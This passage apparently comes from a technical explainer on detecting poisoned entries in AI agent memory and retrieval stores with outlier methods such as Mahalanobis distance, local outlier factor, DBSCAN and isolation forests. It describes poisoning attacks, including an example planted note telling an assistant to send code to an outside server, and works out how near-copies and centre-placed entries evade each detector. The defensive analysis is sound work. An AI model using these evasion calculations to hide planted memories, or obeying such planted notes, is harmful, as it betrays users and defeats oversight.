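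It isn't clear how far these image results carry over to memories. If they do, the low-variance components would hold much of the useful signal, but they are also where underestimated variances most inflate the scores of benign entries, because the detector divides by the variance. Shrinkage keeps these components but reduces their weight, which seems the safer option when the defender doesn't know what an attack will look like.

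### Keeping poison out of the estimates

So far the reference entries have all been benign, but an audit of the whole store may include poisoned entries in the reference set. These shift the mean towards themselves and increase the variance in their own direction, and both changes lower their scores. This is called masking, where several similar outliers make one another look normal. *Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving* (2022) explains the opposite error, swamping, where outliers distort the estimates so much that benign entries look abnormal.

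Masking sets a limit that an attacker can exploit. If an audit estimates m and S from all n entries, and k of these have identical embeddings, none of the k can score above

(n − 1)(1/k − 1/n).

In a store of 1,000 entries with 384-dimensional embeddings, the score limit is about 998 for a single entry, 499 for each of two identical entries and 332 for each of three. The average score is about 384, so three identical poisoned entries always score below average, however far the attacker places them from the other entries. A defender can delete exact duplicates first, but very close paraphrases will still score near the same limit.

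The minimum covariance determinant is a robust estimate designed to prevent this. It looks for the h entries, at least half of the total, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. These entries fit into the smallest ellipsoid, because the determinant measures the ellipsoid's volume. The method computes m and S from them and then scores every entry, including those it left out.

Checking every possible subset would take far too long, so the usual algorithm starts with a small random subset and improves on it. It fits m and S to that subset, computes the distance of every entry, and keeps the h entries with the smallest distances. It then refits m and S to those entries and repeats until the determinant stops falling. Because the result can depend on the starting subset, the algorithm runs from many of them and keeps the fit with the smallest determinant.

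Hubert and colleagues demonstrated the difference on 13 chemical measurements of 59 Italian wines. They found no outliers with the ordinary mean and covariance, but seven with the robust estimates.

The main obstacle for embeddings is again the number of entries. The method requires more than two entries per dimension, and Hubert and colleagues recommend more than five. For 384 dimensions, that means at least 769 entries and preferably more than 1,920, which is more than a typical personal store holds. *The Minimum Regularized Covariance Determinant estimator* (Boudt, Rousseeuw and colleagues, 2017) removes this restriction by mixing the subset's covariance with a fixed target matrix, much as shrinkage does. This version works in any number of dimensions but also loses some of the information about shape.

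Robust estimates also need more clean data to reach the same precision. For ten-dimensional Gaussian data, keeping only half the entries gives variance estimates with 20.5% of the usual efficiency, so they need about five times as much data. Adding back the entries close to the robust centre raises the efficiency to 82%.

A store that mixes topics creates a different problem. The assistant in the earlier example had 300 memories, 140 of them about a software project. The most compact half of that store would probably consist mainly of project notes. Legitimate calendar entries and travel notes would be far from these notes and look like outliers, and so would the note about the penicillin allergy. Finding the clusters first would help, but each cluster would have even fewer entries for a robust estimate.

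### The strongest result, from medical documents

The best evidence that Mahalanobis distance works against planted text comes from a 2024 study of document retrieval by Xian and colleagues. They attacked three medical collections, the largest with about two million documents, using three encoders, five sets of questions and five kinds of planted text. Each poisoned document was a question followed by the planted text, such as a fictitious person's contact details or a false diagnosis.

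Xian and colleagues expected these documents to be nearly orthogonal (perpendicular) to clean ones. They reasoned that the appended text shifts a question's embedding roughly at right angles, and that the clean documents matching a question are also nearly perpendicular to it. Their measurements support the first claim better than the second. The angle between the shift and the question's embedding was between 92° and 99°. The average angle between questions and the clean documents retrieved for them was about 70° with the encoder Contriever, but only 41° to 53° with MedCPT, an encoder trained on medical searches. The detector still worked very well with MedCPT. A simpler explanation for its success may be that questions and reference texts differ in style.

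Xian and colleagues used the shrinkage formula above to handle the dimension of the embeddings, and chose β by cross-validation. They estimated m and S from an anchor set of clean documents associated with the questions the defender wants to protect. The detector flagged any document that scored above the 95th percentile of the anchor set's scores.

Mahalanobis distance detected more than 98% of poisoned documents with MedCPT and with SPECTER, an encoder for scientific text. A filter based on the length of the embedding vectors caught fewer than half. With Contriever, both methods caught over 95%, probably because that encoder gives longer texts longer vectors. Light shrinkage (a small β) worked best. On the PubMed collection, the detection rate fell from 99% at β = 0.001 to 95–96% at β = 0.2, as the shrunk covariance matrix S_β came to reflect less of the data's shape.

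Xian and colleagues also tested the detector on PoisonedRAG, an attack they had not designed, and it filtered out more than 95% of the planted documents. The test is not fully independent, because the black-box version of PoisonedRAG also puts the target question in front of the planted text. An attacker who leaves the question out might be harder to detect. *TrustRAG* (2025) illustrates the risk with an example from general question answering, in which a single malicious document lay among clean ones.

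The study doesn't report how often the detector flagged clean documents outside the anchor set. By construction, about 5% of the anchor documents score above the threshold. But m and S come from the same anchor documents, so new clean documents will tend to score higher. Unless the anchor set has many times more documents than the embeddings have dimensions, the false-alarm rate could be well above 5%.

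The anchor set is also the hardest part to reproduce for an agent. A hospital can assemble thousands of trusted documents and predict many of its staff's questions, but a personal assistant may have only a few hundred memories, some of which may already be poisoned. In Gowda's test on agent memory, Mahalanobis distance was worse than chance at ranking poisoned entries for two of the three attacks.

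## How do local outlier factor and DBSCAN judge a memory by its neighbours?

Mahalanobis distance compares each memory with a centre, and a store that mixes topics may have no benign entries near its centre. Neighbour methods instead compare a memory only with the entries closest to it, so the defender doesn't have to know how many topics there are or what shape their clusters have. The note about the company card, which got the lowest possible score with a single mean, lies far from the nearest entries of either topic, so a neighbour method would give it a high score.

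### Distance to the k-th neighbour

The simplest neighbour score is the distance from a memory to its k-th nearest neighbour, where the defender chooses k. An attacker could bring the score close to zero by planting two similar entries if k is 1, but would need eleven if k is 10, so that each has ten others nearby.

This score uses the same scale everywhere in the store, which penalises honest entries in thinly covered topics. Take an assistant whose project notes are numerous and alike, while its travel notes are few and varied. An attacker plants a note telling the assistant to copy finished code to an outside server. With invented but reasonable distances, the result might be:

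| Entry | Distance to its 10th neighbour | Same distance for its neighbours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical project note (benign) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Typical travel note (benign) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| Note about the outside server (poisoned) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.5 |

Any threshold low enough to flag the poisoned note also flags the typical travel note. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues proved a similar result in *LOF* (2000) for a related rule, which flags a point when too few others lie within a fixed distance. Their example has 400 points in a loose cluster, 100 in a tight one, and a stray point just outside the tight one. If the loose cluster's points are further apart than the stray point is from the tight cluster, every setting that flags the stray point also flags points in the loose cluster.

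The ratio in the last column of the table separates the poisoned note from both benign ones because it compares each entry against the usual spacing in its neighbourhood. Local outlier factor (LOF) is a more refined version of this ratio.

### Local outlier factor, step by step

For a memory p, the calculation has four steps.

1. **k-distance.** Find the distance from p to its k-th nearest neighbour. The entries within that distance are its neighbours.
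2. **Reachability distance.** For each neighbour o, take the larger of two numbers, the actual distance between p and o and the k-distance of o:

   reach(p, o) = max{k-distance(o), d(p, o)}.

3. **Local reachability density.** Average the reachability distances from p to its k neighbours and invert the result:

   lrd(p) = 1 / average of reach(p, o).

4. **Local outlier factor.** Divide each neighbour's density by the density of p, and average the ratios:

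   LOF(p) = average of lrd(o) / lrd(p).

The second step removes some random noise. If p lies only 0.1 from a project note whose k-distance is 0.50, the formula uses 0.50 as their distance, so one chance resemblance doesn't make p's neighbourhood look dense.

If all ten neighbours of the note about the outside server are project notes about 0.75 away, its density is 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33. The project notes have a density of 1/0.50 = 2, so the server note's LOF is 2/1.33 = 1.5. The travel note and its neighbours all have a density of 1/0.90 ≈ 1.11, so its LOF is 1.

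Breunig and colleagues proved that entries deep inside a cluster have a local outlier factor (LOF) close to 1 if the reachability distances within the cluster are similar. For an entry outside a cluster, the LOF depends on how its distances to its neighbours compare with those neighbours' distances to their own neighbours. If the entry's distances are four to six times as large, its LOF is between 4 and 6.

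Local scoring helps with sparse topics but does little for facts that came up only once. The penicillin allergy note was 1.14 from its nearest neighbour, a dental reminder. If the entries around that reminder are usually 0.8 apart, the allergy note scores at least 1.4, almost as high as the poisoned server note. The false bank details were 0.63 from an invoice note and would score about 1 if other invoice notes are equally far apart.

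The original paper also gives little evidence about data like text embeddings. Most of its experiments used data with two or three dimensions, such as the statistics of ice hockey players. In one experiment, Breunig and colleagues ran the method on 64-dimensional colour histograms of television images and reported "reasonable" outliers with scores up to 7. They had no labelled outliers in that data, so they could not calculate a detection rate.

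### How near-copies mask one another

Local outlier factor assumes that an entry's neighbours show what is normal. That assumption fails when the neighbours are also poisoned.

If fifteen poisoned entries are nearly identical and lie far from everything else, then with k = 10, each entry's ten nearest neighbours all come from that group. The neighbours have about the same density as the entry itself, so every density ratio is about 1, and so is the LOF. The group's distance from the benign entries doesn't enter the calculation.

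With k = 20, each poisoned entry has only fourteen companions, so six of its neighbours must be benign. Let D be the distance from the group to those benign entries, and assume that D is three times the benign entries' own typical spacing. The k-distance of every poisoned entry is now D. The second step of the method therefore replaces the tiny distances between the copies with D, and each copy has a density of 1/D. The fourteen companions have the same density and contribute a ratio of 1 each, while the six benign neighbours are three times as dense and contribute 3 each:

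LOF = (14 × 1 + 6 × 3) / 20 = 1.6.

A single poisoned entry at the same distance would have scored 3. More generally, for m near-copies whose distance from the benign entries is r times the benign spacing, and for k of at least m,

LOF = [(m − 1) + (k − m + 1) r] / k.

The formula also requires that the benign neighbours belong to a topic with more than k entries, so that their own spacing doesn't change with k. For r = 3, it gives these scores:

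| Poisoned entries | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 15 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.05 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.05 |

The row for 20 entries matches the number that AgentPoison planted in the driving agent's memory. Setting k equal to the size of the group is barely enough, because each entry then has just one benign neighbour. To raise the score of m copies to a threshold T, the defender needs

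k ≥ (m − 1)(r − 1) / (r − T).

With r = 3 and a threshold of 2, fifteen copies require k = 28.

Attacks on document retrieval often produce near-copies, plausibly because an attacker who wants several otherwise irrelevant passages to rank highly for one query has to move them all towards that query (*BiRD*, 2026). In agent memory, the danger depends on how the store saves text. Gowda found that Mem0's rewriting removed the structure AgentPoison relies on, and the attack's retrieval success fell to zero.

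A defender can't simply choose a very large k, because the formula applies equally to honest entries. Fifteen genuine notes about a kitchen renovation also score 1.6 at k = 20 if they lie as far from the user's other memories as the fifteen copies do. The notes may be much less alike than the copies, but this doesn't change their score, because the reachability distance replaces every distance within each group with D.

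Breunig and colleagues use three clusters of 10, 35 and 500 points to show another effect of a large k. The 10 points are strong outliers for k between 10 and 35. From k = 36, the neighbourhoods of the 35 points begin to include some of the 10, and the two clusters then have similar outlier scores. From k = 45, the neighbourhoods of both small clusters begin to include points from the cluster of 500, and both clusters start to register as outliers relative to it. In a memory store, a large k could therefore flag an entire legitimate topic along with the poison.

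So k should be larger than the number of similar entries an attacker can plant and smaller than the smallest topic the defender wants to protect. In a store of 100 memories with about 14 per topic, any k above 13 includes neighbours from other topics. If the attacker can plant 15 entries in that store, no value of k meets both conditions.

Breunig and colleagues recommend trying a range of values and ranking each entry by its highest score. They set the lower end at 10 or more, because smaller values gave some points high scores even in evenly spread data. The upper end should be the size of the largest group that the user would still regard as outliers. The machine-learning toolkit Weka follows this approach, and its documentation page, *public class LOF*, lists a default range of 10 to 40. With r = 3, the fifteen copies have a highest score of 2.3 over that range, but so do the renovation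 notes.

Masking can also make true memories look suspicious. Suppose the fifteen copies are 0.05 apart and lie close to a genuine memory that they contradict. With k = 10, the genuine memory has five benign neighbours and five poisoned ones, all 0.6 away, and benign entries are usually 0.6 apart. The copies have a density of 1/0.05 = 20, twelve times that of the genuine memory. Its LOF is therefore (5 × 1 + 5 × 12)/10 = 6.5, while the copies score 1. A defender who deletes the highest-scoring entries would remove the genuine memory and leave the poisoned copies in place. With k = 20, the copies' density falls to that of their surroundings, and both the copies and the genuine memory score about 1.

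If an entry has at least k exact duplicates, its average reachability distance is zero, so local outlier factor divides by zero and gives the entry infinite density. Breunig and colleagues assume that there are no duplicates, but they suggest handling them by counting only neighbours at different positions towards k. An agent that saves the same reminder every week would need this correction even without an attacker.

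### DBSCAN

Ester, Kriegel and colleagues (1996), in *A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise*, introduced DBSCAN to find clusters of any shape. It needs a radius ε and a minimum number of entries, MinPts, and it sorts the entries into three kinds:

- A **core point** has at least MinPts entries within distance ε, counting itself.
- A **border point** has fewer, but lies within ε of a core point.
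- A **noise point** is neither.

DBSCAN starts a cluster from any core point and adds every point within ε of it. It does the same for each new core point it reaches, until there is nothing left to add. It then starts another cluster from a core point that isn't yet in one. Clusters can be long or curved because their members only have to form a chain. When used as an outlier detector, DBSCAN flags the noise points.

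DBSCAN is closely related to the simple neighbour score. With MinPts = 11, an entry is a core point exactly when its tenth neighbour lies within ε. An entry is noise if its tenth neighbour is farther away than ε and it is not within ε of a core point. DBSCAN doesn't score entries, so the defender can't rank the flagged ones by how unusual they are.

An attacker can avoid DBSCAN's noise label in two ways. One is to add a false entry that lies within ε of a core point, as the colleague's false email address probably would. The other is to add at least MinPts near-identical entries far from everything else, because they are then all core points and form their own cluster. With MinPts = 10, nine isolated copies are all noise, but ten form a cluster. The local outlier factor score changes more gradually, falling a little with each copy.

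DBSCAN at least reports the new cluster, so the defender can check its size and how tightly packed it is. The copies might be 0.05 apart and the renovation notes 0.5, a difference that local outlier factor discards at k = 20. GuardRAG uses this kind of information to find tight groups of poisoned documents, and Jiao and colleagues tried DBSCAN as one of four clustering methods. But DBSCAN merges two groups if the gap between them is ε or less, so copies planted that close to a large honest topic become part of its cluster.

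Ester and colleagues propose choosing ε from a plot. The defender computes each entry's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour and plots the distances from largest to smallest. The curve should fall steeply across the isolated entries and then flatten. ε is the distance at which the first flat stretch, or "valley", begins. They used k = 4 for two-dimensional data and found that larger values of k made little difference to the curve. They had a person pick the point because software had trouble finding the valley. The program can suggest a point if the user can estimate the percentage of noise, but a defender seldom knows what share of a store is poisoned.

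The plot sets ε to suit the least dense cluster, and the same radius then applies everywhere. In the earlier example, the travel notes were the thinnest topic, with tenth neighbours at 0.90. These are the results for three radii, with MinPts = 11:

| ε | Typical project notes (0.50) | Note about the outside server (0.75) | Typical travel notes (0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | In a cluster | Noise | Noise |
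| 0.80 | In a cluster | In a cluster | Noise |
| 0.95 | In a cluster | In a cluster | In a cluster |

No radius lets DBSCAN flag the poisoned note without also flagging the travel notes. Ester and colleagues suggest running DBSCAN again inside a cluster with a higher MinPts, which separates groups that the first run merged. This second run would help here only if the defender already suspected that the project cluster contained something else.

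The choice of ε also matters in practice. *CamoDocs* (2026), which presents an attack on document retrieval that deliberately scatters its passages, reports that DBSCAN labelled nearly all documents as noise at some values of ε and formed only loose clusters at others.

### HDBSCAN's outlier score

HDBSCAN* is a later version of DBSCAN that considers every radius, so the user sets only MinPts. Ghosh, Naldi and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Parameter-free Outlier Detection using HDBSCAN* Outlier Profiles*, describe its outlier score, GLOSH. For each entry x, let ε(x) be the smallest radius at which x becomes a core point, and let ε_min be the same radius for the densest entry in the cluster that x then belongs to. The score is

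GLOSH(x) = 1 − ε_min / ε(x),

which is 0 for the densest entry and approaches 1 for very isolated ones. If the densest project note has a radius of 0.40, the poisoned note at 0.75 scores 0.47. If the densest travel note has a radius of 0.80, a typical one at 0.90 scores 0.11, provided that the travel notes still form a separate cluster at that radius.

The score adjusts to each topic's density, but near-copies can still mask one another. If there are at least MinPts of them, they form a cluster whose members have about the same density, so they all score near 0. Ghosh and colleagues tested small clumps of outliers in artificial two-dimensional data. When MinPts was low, several outliers scored below ordinary points, and results improved once it was large enough. For outliers close to a normal cluster, setting MinPts too high also reduced accuracy. They therefore propose choosing the value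 at which the scores of different points begin to change at similar rates. This rule needs no labelled examples, but they developed it on data where they knew which points were outliers.

### What high dimension does to neighbours

Ester and colleagues left high-dimensional data to future work, particularly the shape of the sorted distance plot. Distances between random points become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. If vectors are spread evenly over all directions, the cosine similarity between two random vectors is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.05 for d = 384. Nearly all pairs are then 1.30 to 1.52 apart. Among 1,000 such vectors, the tenth-nearest neighbour would be about 1.33 away and the average entry 1.41, only 6% further. The sorted distance plot would be almost flat, with no clear valley.

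Real embeddings are less extreme because texts on the same subject lie close together. Distances between embeddings still have an upper limit, which limits an outlier's score. Two unrelated texts whose embeddings are at right angles lie √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. If benign memories on a topic are usually 0.68 apart, an entry at right angles to all of them has a LOF of about 2.1. The masking example assumed a factor of three, which would require benign memories to be no more than 0.47 apart.

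Measured distances suggest even smaller ratios. In the four cases tabulated earlier from Jiao and colleagues' document-retrieval tests, poisoned documents were on average 0.9 to 1.25 times as far from benign documents as benign documents were from each other. These averages are over search results, so they only roughly indicate distances to near neighbours in a full store. At a ratio of 1.25, a lone poisoned entry would score 1.25, and each of fifteen copies at k = 20 would score (14 + 6 × 1.25)/20 ≈ 1.08. Ordinary variation among benign entries could easily hide a difference that small.

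A suitable DBSCAN radius also depends on the encoder. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, compared hostile statements with randomly chosen search queries. The average cosine similarity was 0.016 with the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 but 0.685 with E5, which gives even unrelated texts similar vectors. The corresponding distances are 1.40 and 0.79. A radius of 0.9 might therefore separate topics with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, but with E5 it would put almost every text within the radius of every other. Local outlier factor is less sensitive to such changes because it uses ratios, but a developer who replaces the encoder still has to recheck the threshold.

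High-dimensional data also tend to contain hubs, points that are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. A point near the middle of a group is likely to be one. If many vectors of length one have a cosine similarity of c with each other, each has a similarity of about √c with their average direction. For c = 0.5, the vectors are 1.00 apart, but the unit vector in their average direction is about 0.77 from each. A poisoned entry there would have a lower nearest-neighbour distance than any benign entry and would be a core point for DBSCAN whenever the benign ones are. Its LOF would be about 1, because its reachability distance from each neighbour can't be less than that neighbour's k-distance.

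### GASLITE and the middle of a topic

Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack on document search, GASLITE, aims for the middle of a group of queries. The attacker collects sample queries Q on a subject, such as Harry Potter, and writes a hostile statement about it. An optimiser then adds about 100 tokens (words or word fragments) to make the passage p as similar as possible to the average query:

maximise E(p) · (average of E(q) over the queries q in Q).

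To insert several passages, the attacker first divides the queries into groups and writes one passage for each group. Tests on eight subjects used ten such passages in a collection of 8.8 million. On average, at least one of the ten appeared in the top ten results for 38% of new queries on the subject with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and 70% with E5. The attacker needs access to the encoder's weights, but not to the collection.

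Ben-Tov and Sharif used local outlier factor to plan their attack, GASLITE. When they compared ways of grouping the target queries, one option removed the 5% most outlying queries before clustering and another used DBSCAN, but plain k-means did better overall than both. The defences they tested filtered out passages with unnatural wording or unusually long embedding vectors, so their results don't show whether local outlier factor would detect GASLITE's passages.

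Neighbour methods may miss a poisoned entry in the middle of its target queries if the agent uses earlier queries as search keys. That point would also be the middle of the benign entries on the same subject, where these methods give the lowest outlier scores. In a collection of documents, the queries and documents may occupy different regions, so a poisoned passage in the middle of the queries could still stand out from the documents around it.

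### Entries that arrive one at a time

Masking requires several poisoned entries to be in the store together. A detector that checks each entry before the agent saves it can prevent masking if the first poisoned entry scores high enough to be rejected. With k = 10 and r = 3, the first copy scores 3, and each stored copy lowers the next one's score by 0.2 until the eleventh scores 1. At a threshold of 1.5, the detector would reject the first copy, and the second would also score 3 because the first was never stored. But if the detector only logs warnings and the agent saves the entries anyway, the ninth copy would pass without a warning.

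The same rule can keep a legitimate new topic out of memory. When a user takes up a hobby or changes jobs, the first note about it has no close neighbours. If the detector rejects that note, the next one also has no close neighbours, and the agent never learns about the change. Holding flagged entries in a separate list and scoring them again later would let the topic form, but it would also give an attacker time to add more copies of a poisoned entry.

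An agent can copy a poisoned entry's content into other memories, which Yang and colleagues call propagation. This gives the entry similar neighbours without further work by the attacker. A lone entry that would have had a high outlier score in its first week could be part of a cluster by the first audit. This is a reason to store each entry's score from the day it arrived as well as the latest one.

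A new entry can also change the results for old ones. Under local outlier factor, it may become one of their neighbours, which changes their densities and then the scores of other entries nearby. Under DBSCAN, it can turn a noise point into a border or core point, or merge two clusters. For a personal store, the simplest solution is to recompute everything, since 1,000 entries have only 499,500 pairs to compare.

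### Removing copies before scoring

One way to stop near-copies from masking one another is to keep only one entry from each set before computing scores. The fifteen copies become one entry, which scores 3 instead of 1. Deduplication also removes the infinite densities that exact duplicates cause.

Deduplication also hides the number of copies, in this case fifteen, which is itself evidence. *SeCon-RAG* (2025), a defence for document retrieval, groups documents with k-means and removes those packed too tightly around the centre of a group, on the grounds that attackers often reuse the same phrasing or template. Such a filter would find nothing after deduplication. A defender can keep both kinds of evidence by scoring one representative of each set and recording the number of copies next to it. A high number doesn't prove poisoning, because a weekly reminder would reach 52 copies in a year.

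The similarity cut-off is harder to choose. At 0.95, deduplication removes word-for-word copies and light edits. But the poisoned passages in Jiao and colleagues' tests of black-box PoisonedRAG had an average similarity of about 0.93, so this cut-off would miss many of them. Lowering it to 0.90 would catch more, but would also merge some memories about the same subject that differ in meaning. The false note that the user can take penicillin had a similarity of 0.90 to the true note that the user is allergic to it. Deduplication would treat the two as copies, and if it kept the newer note, it would delete the true one.

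## How does an isolation forest score a memory?

An isolation forest cuts the data at random and counts how many cuts it takes to leave an entry on its own, on the assumption that unusual entries need fewer. Unlike Mahalanobis distance and the neighbour methods, it doesn't measure distances. Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced the method in *Isolation Forest* (2008) as an alternative to detectors that first build a profile of normal data.

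### From random cuts to a score

The algorithm builds many trees and averages their results:

1. **Subsample.** Draw a small number of entries at random from the store.
2. **Cut.** Pick one coordinate of the embeddings at random, then pick a random value between the smallest and largest that the sampled entries have on that coordinate. Entries with lower values go left and the others go right.
3. **Repeat.** Cut each side again in the same way until every entry is alone or the branch reaches a depth limit. The limit is the base-2 logarithm of the subsample size, rounded up. A branch also stops if its entries are identical, as *RIFT* (2026) notes.
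4. **Measure.** Send each memory down every tree, count the cuts it passes, and average these path lengths over the trees.

The implementation in Weka uses 100 trees and subsamples of 256 by default, which gives a depth limit of 8.

To turn the average path length E[h] into an outlier score, the method compares it with the average path in a random tree of n entries, where n is the subsample size:

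s = 2^(−E[h]/c(n)), with c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n.

Here H(i) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i. For n = 256, H(255) is about 6.12, so c is 12.24 − 1.99, or about 10.2. A memory with an average path of 6 scores 2^(−6/10.2) ≈ 0.67, and one with an average path of 10.2 scores 0.50. Entries that are very easy to isolate score near 1.

If a branch reaches the depth limit with several entries still together, the algorithm adds an estimate of how many more cuts it would take to isolate each one. For example, a memory that stops at depth 8 in a group of ten gets a path length of 8 + c(10) ≈ 11.9.

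### What subsampling does about near-copies

Near-copies can mask one another here too, because the cuts that separate them from the benign entries don't separate them from each other. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived a formula that shows this exactly for data with one coordinate. If the values in increasing order are x₁, …, xₙ, the expected path length of xᵢ is the sum of

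- (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xᵢ − xⱼ₋₁) for j from 2 to i, and
- (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xⱼ − xᵢ) for j from i + 1 to n.

Suppose five benign entries lie at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and an attacker plants entries from 12 upwards, 0.1 apart. Without subsampling or a depth limit, the expected path lengths are:

| Poisoned entries | Poisoned entry (the middle one of five) | Benign entry at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
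| 5 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

A single poisoned entry is easy to isolate, but when there are five, the middle one looks more normal than the benign entry. Zheng and colleagues proved that the gap between a group at the edge of the data and the benign entries must grow with the square of the group's size to expose every member, so twice as many copies require about four times the gap. They also found that isolation forests are relatively insensitive to a single outlier between two clusters, such as a note that falls between two topics. These proofs cover only one-dimensional data and trees built from all the data.

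Subsampling helps by thinning out the group. If an attacker plants 15 near-copies in a store of 3,800 entries, a subsample of 256 contains one of them on average. In smaller stores it contains more. Suppose it takes six cuts on average to separate the group from the benign entries. Separating m copies from each other takes about c(m) more:

| Entries in the store | Copies in an average subsample | Average path | Score |
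|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 | 1 | 6.0 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 8.2 | 0.58 |
| 300 | 13 | 10.4 | 0.50 |

These sizes are realistic for agent memory, since Gowda tested stores of 1,000 benign entries and 5 to 15 poisoned ones. In a store of 256 entries or fewer, the default setting does no subsampling.

The defender can choose a smaller subsample. If each tree used 20 of the store's 300 entries, it would again contain one copy on average. But 20 entries would poorly represent a personal store with seven kinds of memory, and a true fact that came up only once would also be easy to isolate.

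*Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2012) calls the isolation forest robust against masking. *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* (Pelletier, 2024) proves that as the sample grows, the method fails to detect dense groups of outliers, although a few scattered outliers in the training data do little harm. The two claims are compatible if subsampling breaks up the group, as it does in a large store with few copies. *On Detecting Clustered Anomalies Using SCiForest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2010) presents a version designed for grouped outliers. It cuts along several coordinates at once and positions each cut so that the entries on each side are more alike.

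### One coordinate out of 384

An isolation forest makes each cut along a single coordinate. In a table of bank transactions, a single column such as the amount can reveal an outlier, but a single coordinate of an embedding usually has no meaning of its own. If a developer rotated all the embeddings together, their cosine similarities would stay the same and the agent would retrieve the same memories, but the forest could give those memories different scores.

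With a depth limit of 8, a path tests at most eight of 384 coordinates, or about 2%. Over 100 trees, a memory's paths test any given coordinate about twice on average. If a poisoned entry differs from the benign ones on a single coordinate, most trees will not test that coordinate. *SDCOR* (2020) adds that an unhelpful choice of coordinate near the top of a tree is more likely to cause detection errors as the number of dimensions grows.

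A difference spread thinly over all the coordinates is also hard to isolate. Let b be the typical distance between benign entries on a topic, and p the typical distance from a poisoned entry to them. The squared distance from the poisoned entry to the topic's mean is then about p² − b²/2, compared with b²/2 for a benign entry. If the differences are spread evenly, the poisoned entry's deviation on a typical coordinate is larger than a benign entry's by a factor of

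√(2p²/b² − 1).

Tests by Jiao and colleagues on document retrieval provide realistic distances. In the most favourable case tabulated earlier, b was 0.65 and p was 0.81, which gives a factor of 1.45. If the values on each coordinate are roughly Gaussian, 256 benign entries span about 2.8 standard deviations either side of the mean. A lone poisoned document would fall inside that span on about 95% of coordinates, so no single cut on those coordinates could separate it from all the benign ones. Its squared distance from the mean, which sums the small differences across all coordinates, would be 2.1 times that of a benign document.

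Liu and colleagues report that isolation forests work well on high-dimensional data with many irrelevant attributes. This may not hold for embeddings, where the useful signal is often a small difference on each of many coordinates.

Tests on text suggest that the weakness matters in practice. Xiao and Fan (2025), in *Text-ADBench*, ran ten detectors on 12 text datasets, using 33 embeddings of each. The detectors trained on normal texts and then had to pick out texts of another class, such as spam or articles on another subject. These are the average AUROCs for three of them:

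| Detector | All embeddings | Best embedding for each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Distance to the third neighbour | 0.78 | 0.91 |

Only ECOD, which also examines each coordinate separately, had a lower average than the isolation forest among the ten detectors. When the outliers were negative film reviews among positive ones, the isolation forest averaged 0.48, slightly worse than chance, and the third-neighbour distance reached only 0.57. None of the outliers were attacks, and each detector trained on at least 3,000 normal texts, so results could be quite different for a small memory store under attack.

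### Slanted cuts and projection

Axis-parallel cuts can also make empty regions look normal. Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner demonstrate this in *Extended Isolation Forest* (2018) with two clusters centred on (0, 10) and (10, 0). A point at (0, 0) shares its first coordinate with one cluster and its second with the other. Cuts through the clusters extend across the whole plane, so many of them also pass near (0, 0). The point therefore gets a low outlier score even though it has no neighbours. A poisoned memory could go unnoticed in the same way if each of its coordinates is ordinary and only the combination is unusual.

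The extended isolation forest uses slanted cuts to avoid this. At each branch, it draws a random direction v and a random point a within the range of the data, and sends a memory x to the left if

(x − a) · v ≤ 0.

The average path length and the score work as before. In the test with two clusters, slanted cuts raised the AUROC from 0.869 to 0.999. The gains were smaller on real data, where the AUROC rose from 0.888 to 0.915 for heart measurements with 21 dimensions and from 0.714 to 0.778 for satellite data with 36.

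Those datasets have far fewer dimensions than text embeddings. *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) argues that slanted cuts are particularly effective for high-dimensional data whose features depend on one another in complex ways. Slanted cuts remove the dependence on the encoder's arbitrary axes, but a random direction in 384 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the direction in which a poisoned entry differs, so most slanted cuts also capture only a small part of the difference. In the example from document retrieval, the factor would again be about 1.45. Some versions also combine only a few coordinates in each cut. *Revisiting randomized choices in isolation forests* (2021) describes the extended method as using "only a couple of variables at a time", although Hariri and colleagues also allow cuts that use all of them.

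The defender could also replace the 384 coordinates with the 20 principal components that have the most variance. Eight cuts can then test up to 40% of the components, but as with Mahalanobis distance, this may discard the direction that separates the poison. Alternatively, the defender could rotate the data onto the principal components and keep them all. An isolation forest picks every coordinate equally often and cuts within its observed range, so a component with little variance counts as much as one with a lot. An entry that is unusual on a low-variance component would then be easy to isolate, but only in the few trees that cut on that component.

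Xiao and Fan tested only the standard isolation forest, without projecting the embeddings first, so their results don't show how much either change would help on text.

### The whole store or the retrieved entries

A defender can build the trees from the whole store or only from the entries that a query has just retrieved. Retrieved entries are all about roughly the same subject, so a difference in topic is less likely to cause a false alarm. But with ten entries, the depth limit is only 4 and c(10) is about 3.9. With three, every tree that separates them isolates one entry with a single cut and the other two with a second, so the scores can only show which entry is easiest to separate from the others.

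Some entry always gets the highest anomaly score, even when all the entries are benign. If a tight group of poisoned entries fills half the results, as in the Schmeichel search, the benign entries will usually score highest. *CamoDocs* tested an isolation forest on document retrieval, in a setting where poisoned documents could outnumber the others.

Trees built in advance from the store can score retrieved entries against hundreds of memories, but those memories may include poisoned ones. If a tree's subsample contains no similar poisoned entry, a poisoned memory follows cuts made among benign entries and ends up in a leaf with one or more of them. Its path length doesn't reflect the empty space between it and those entries, so the path may be no shorter than that of a benign memory at the edge of the data.

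### Running cost and random seeds

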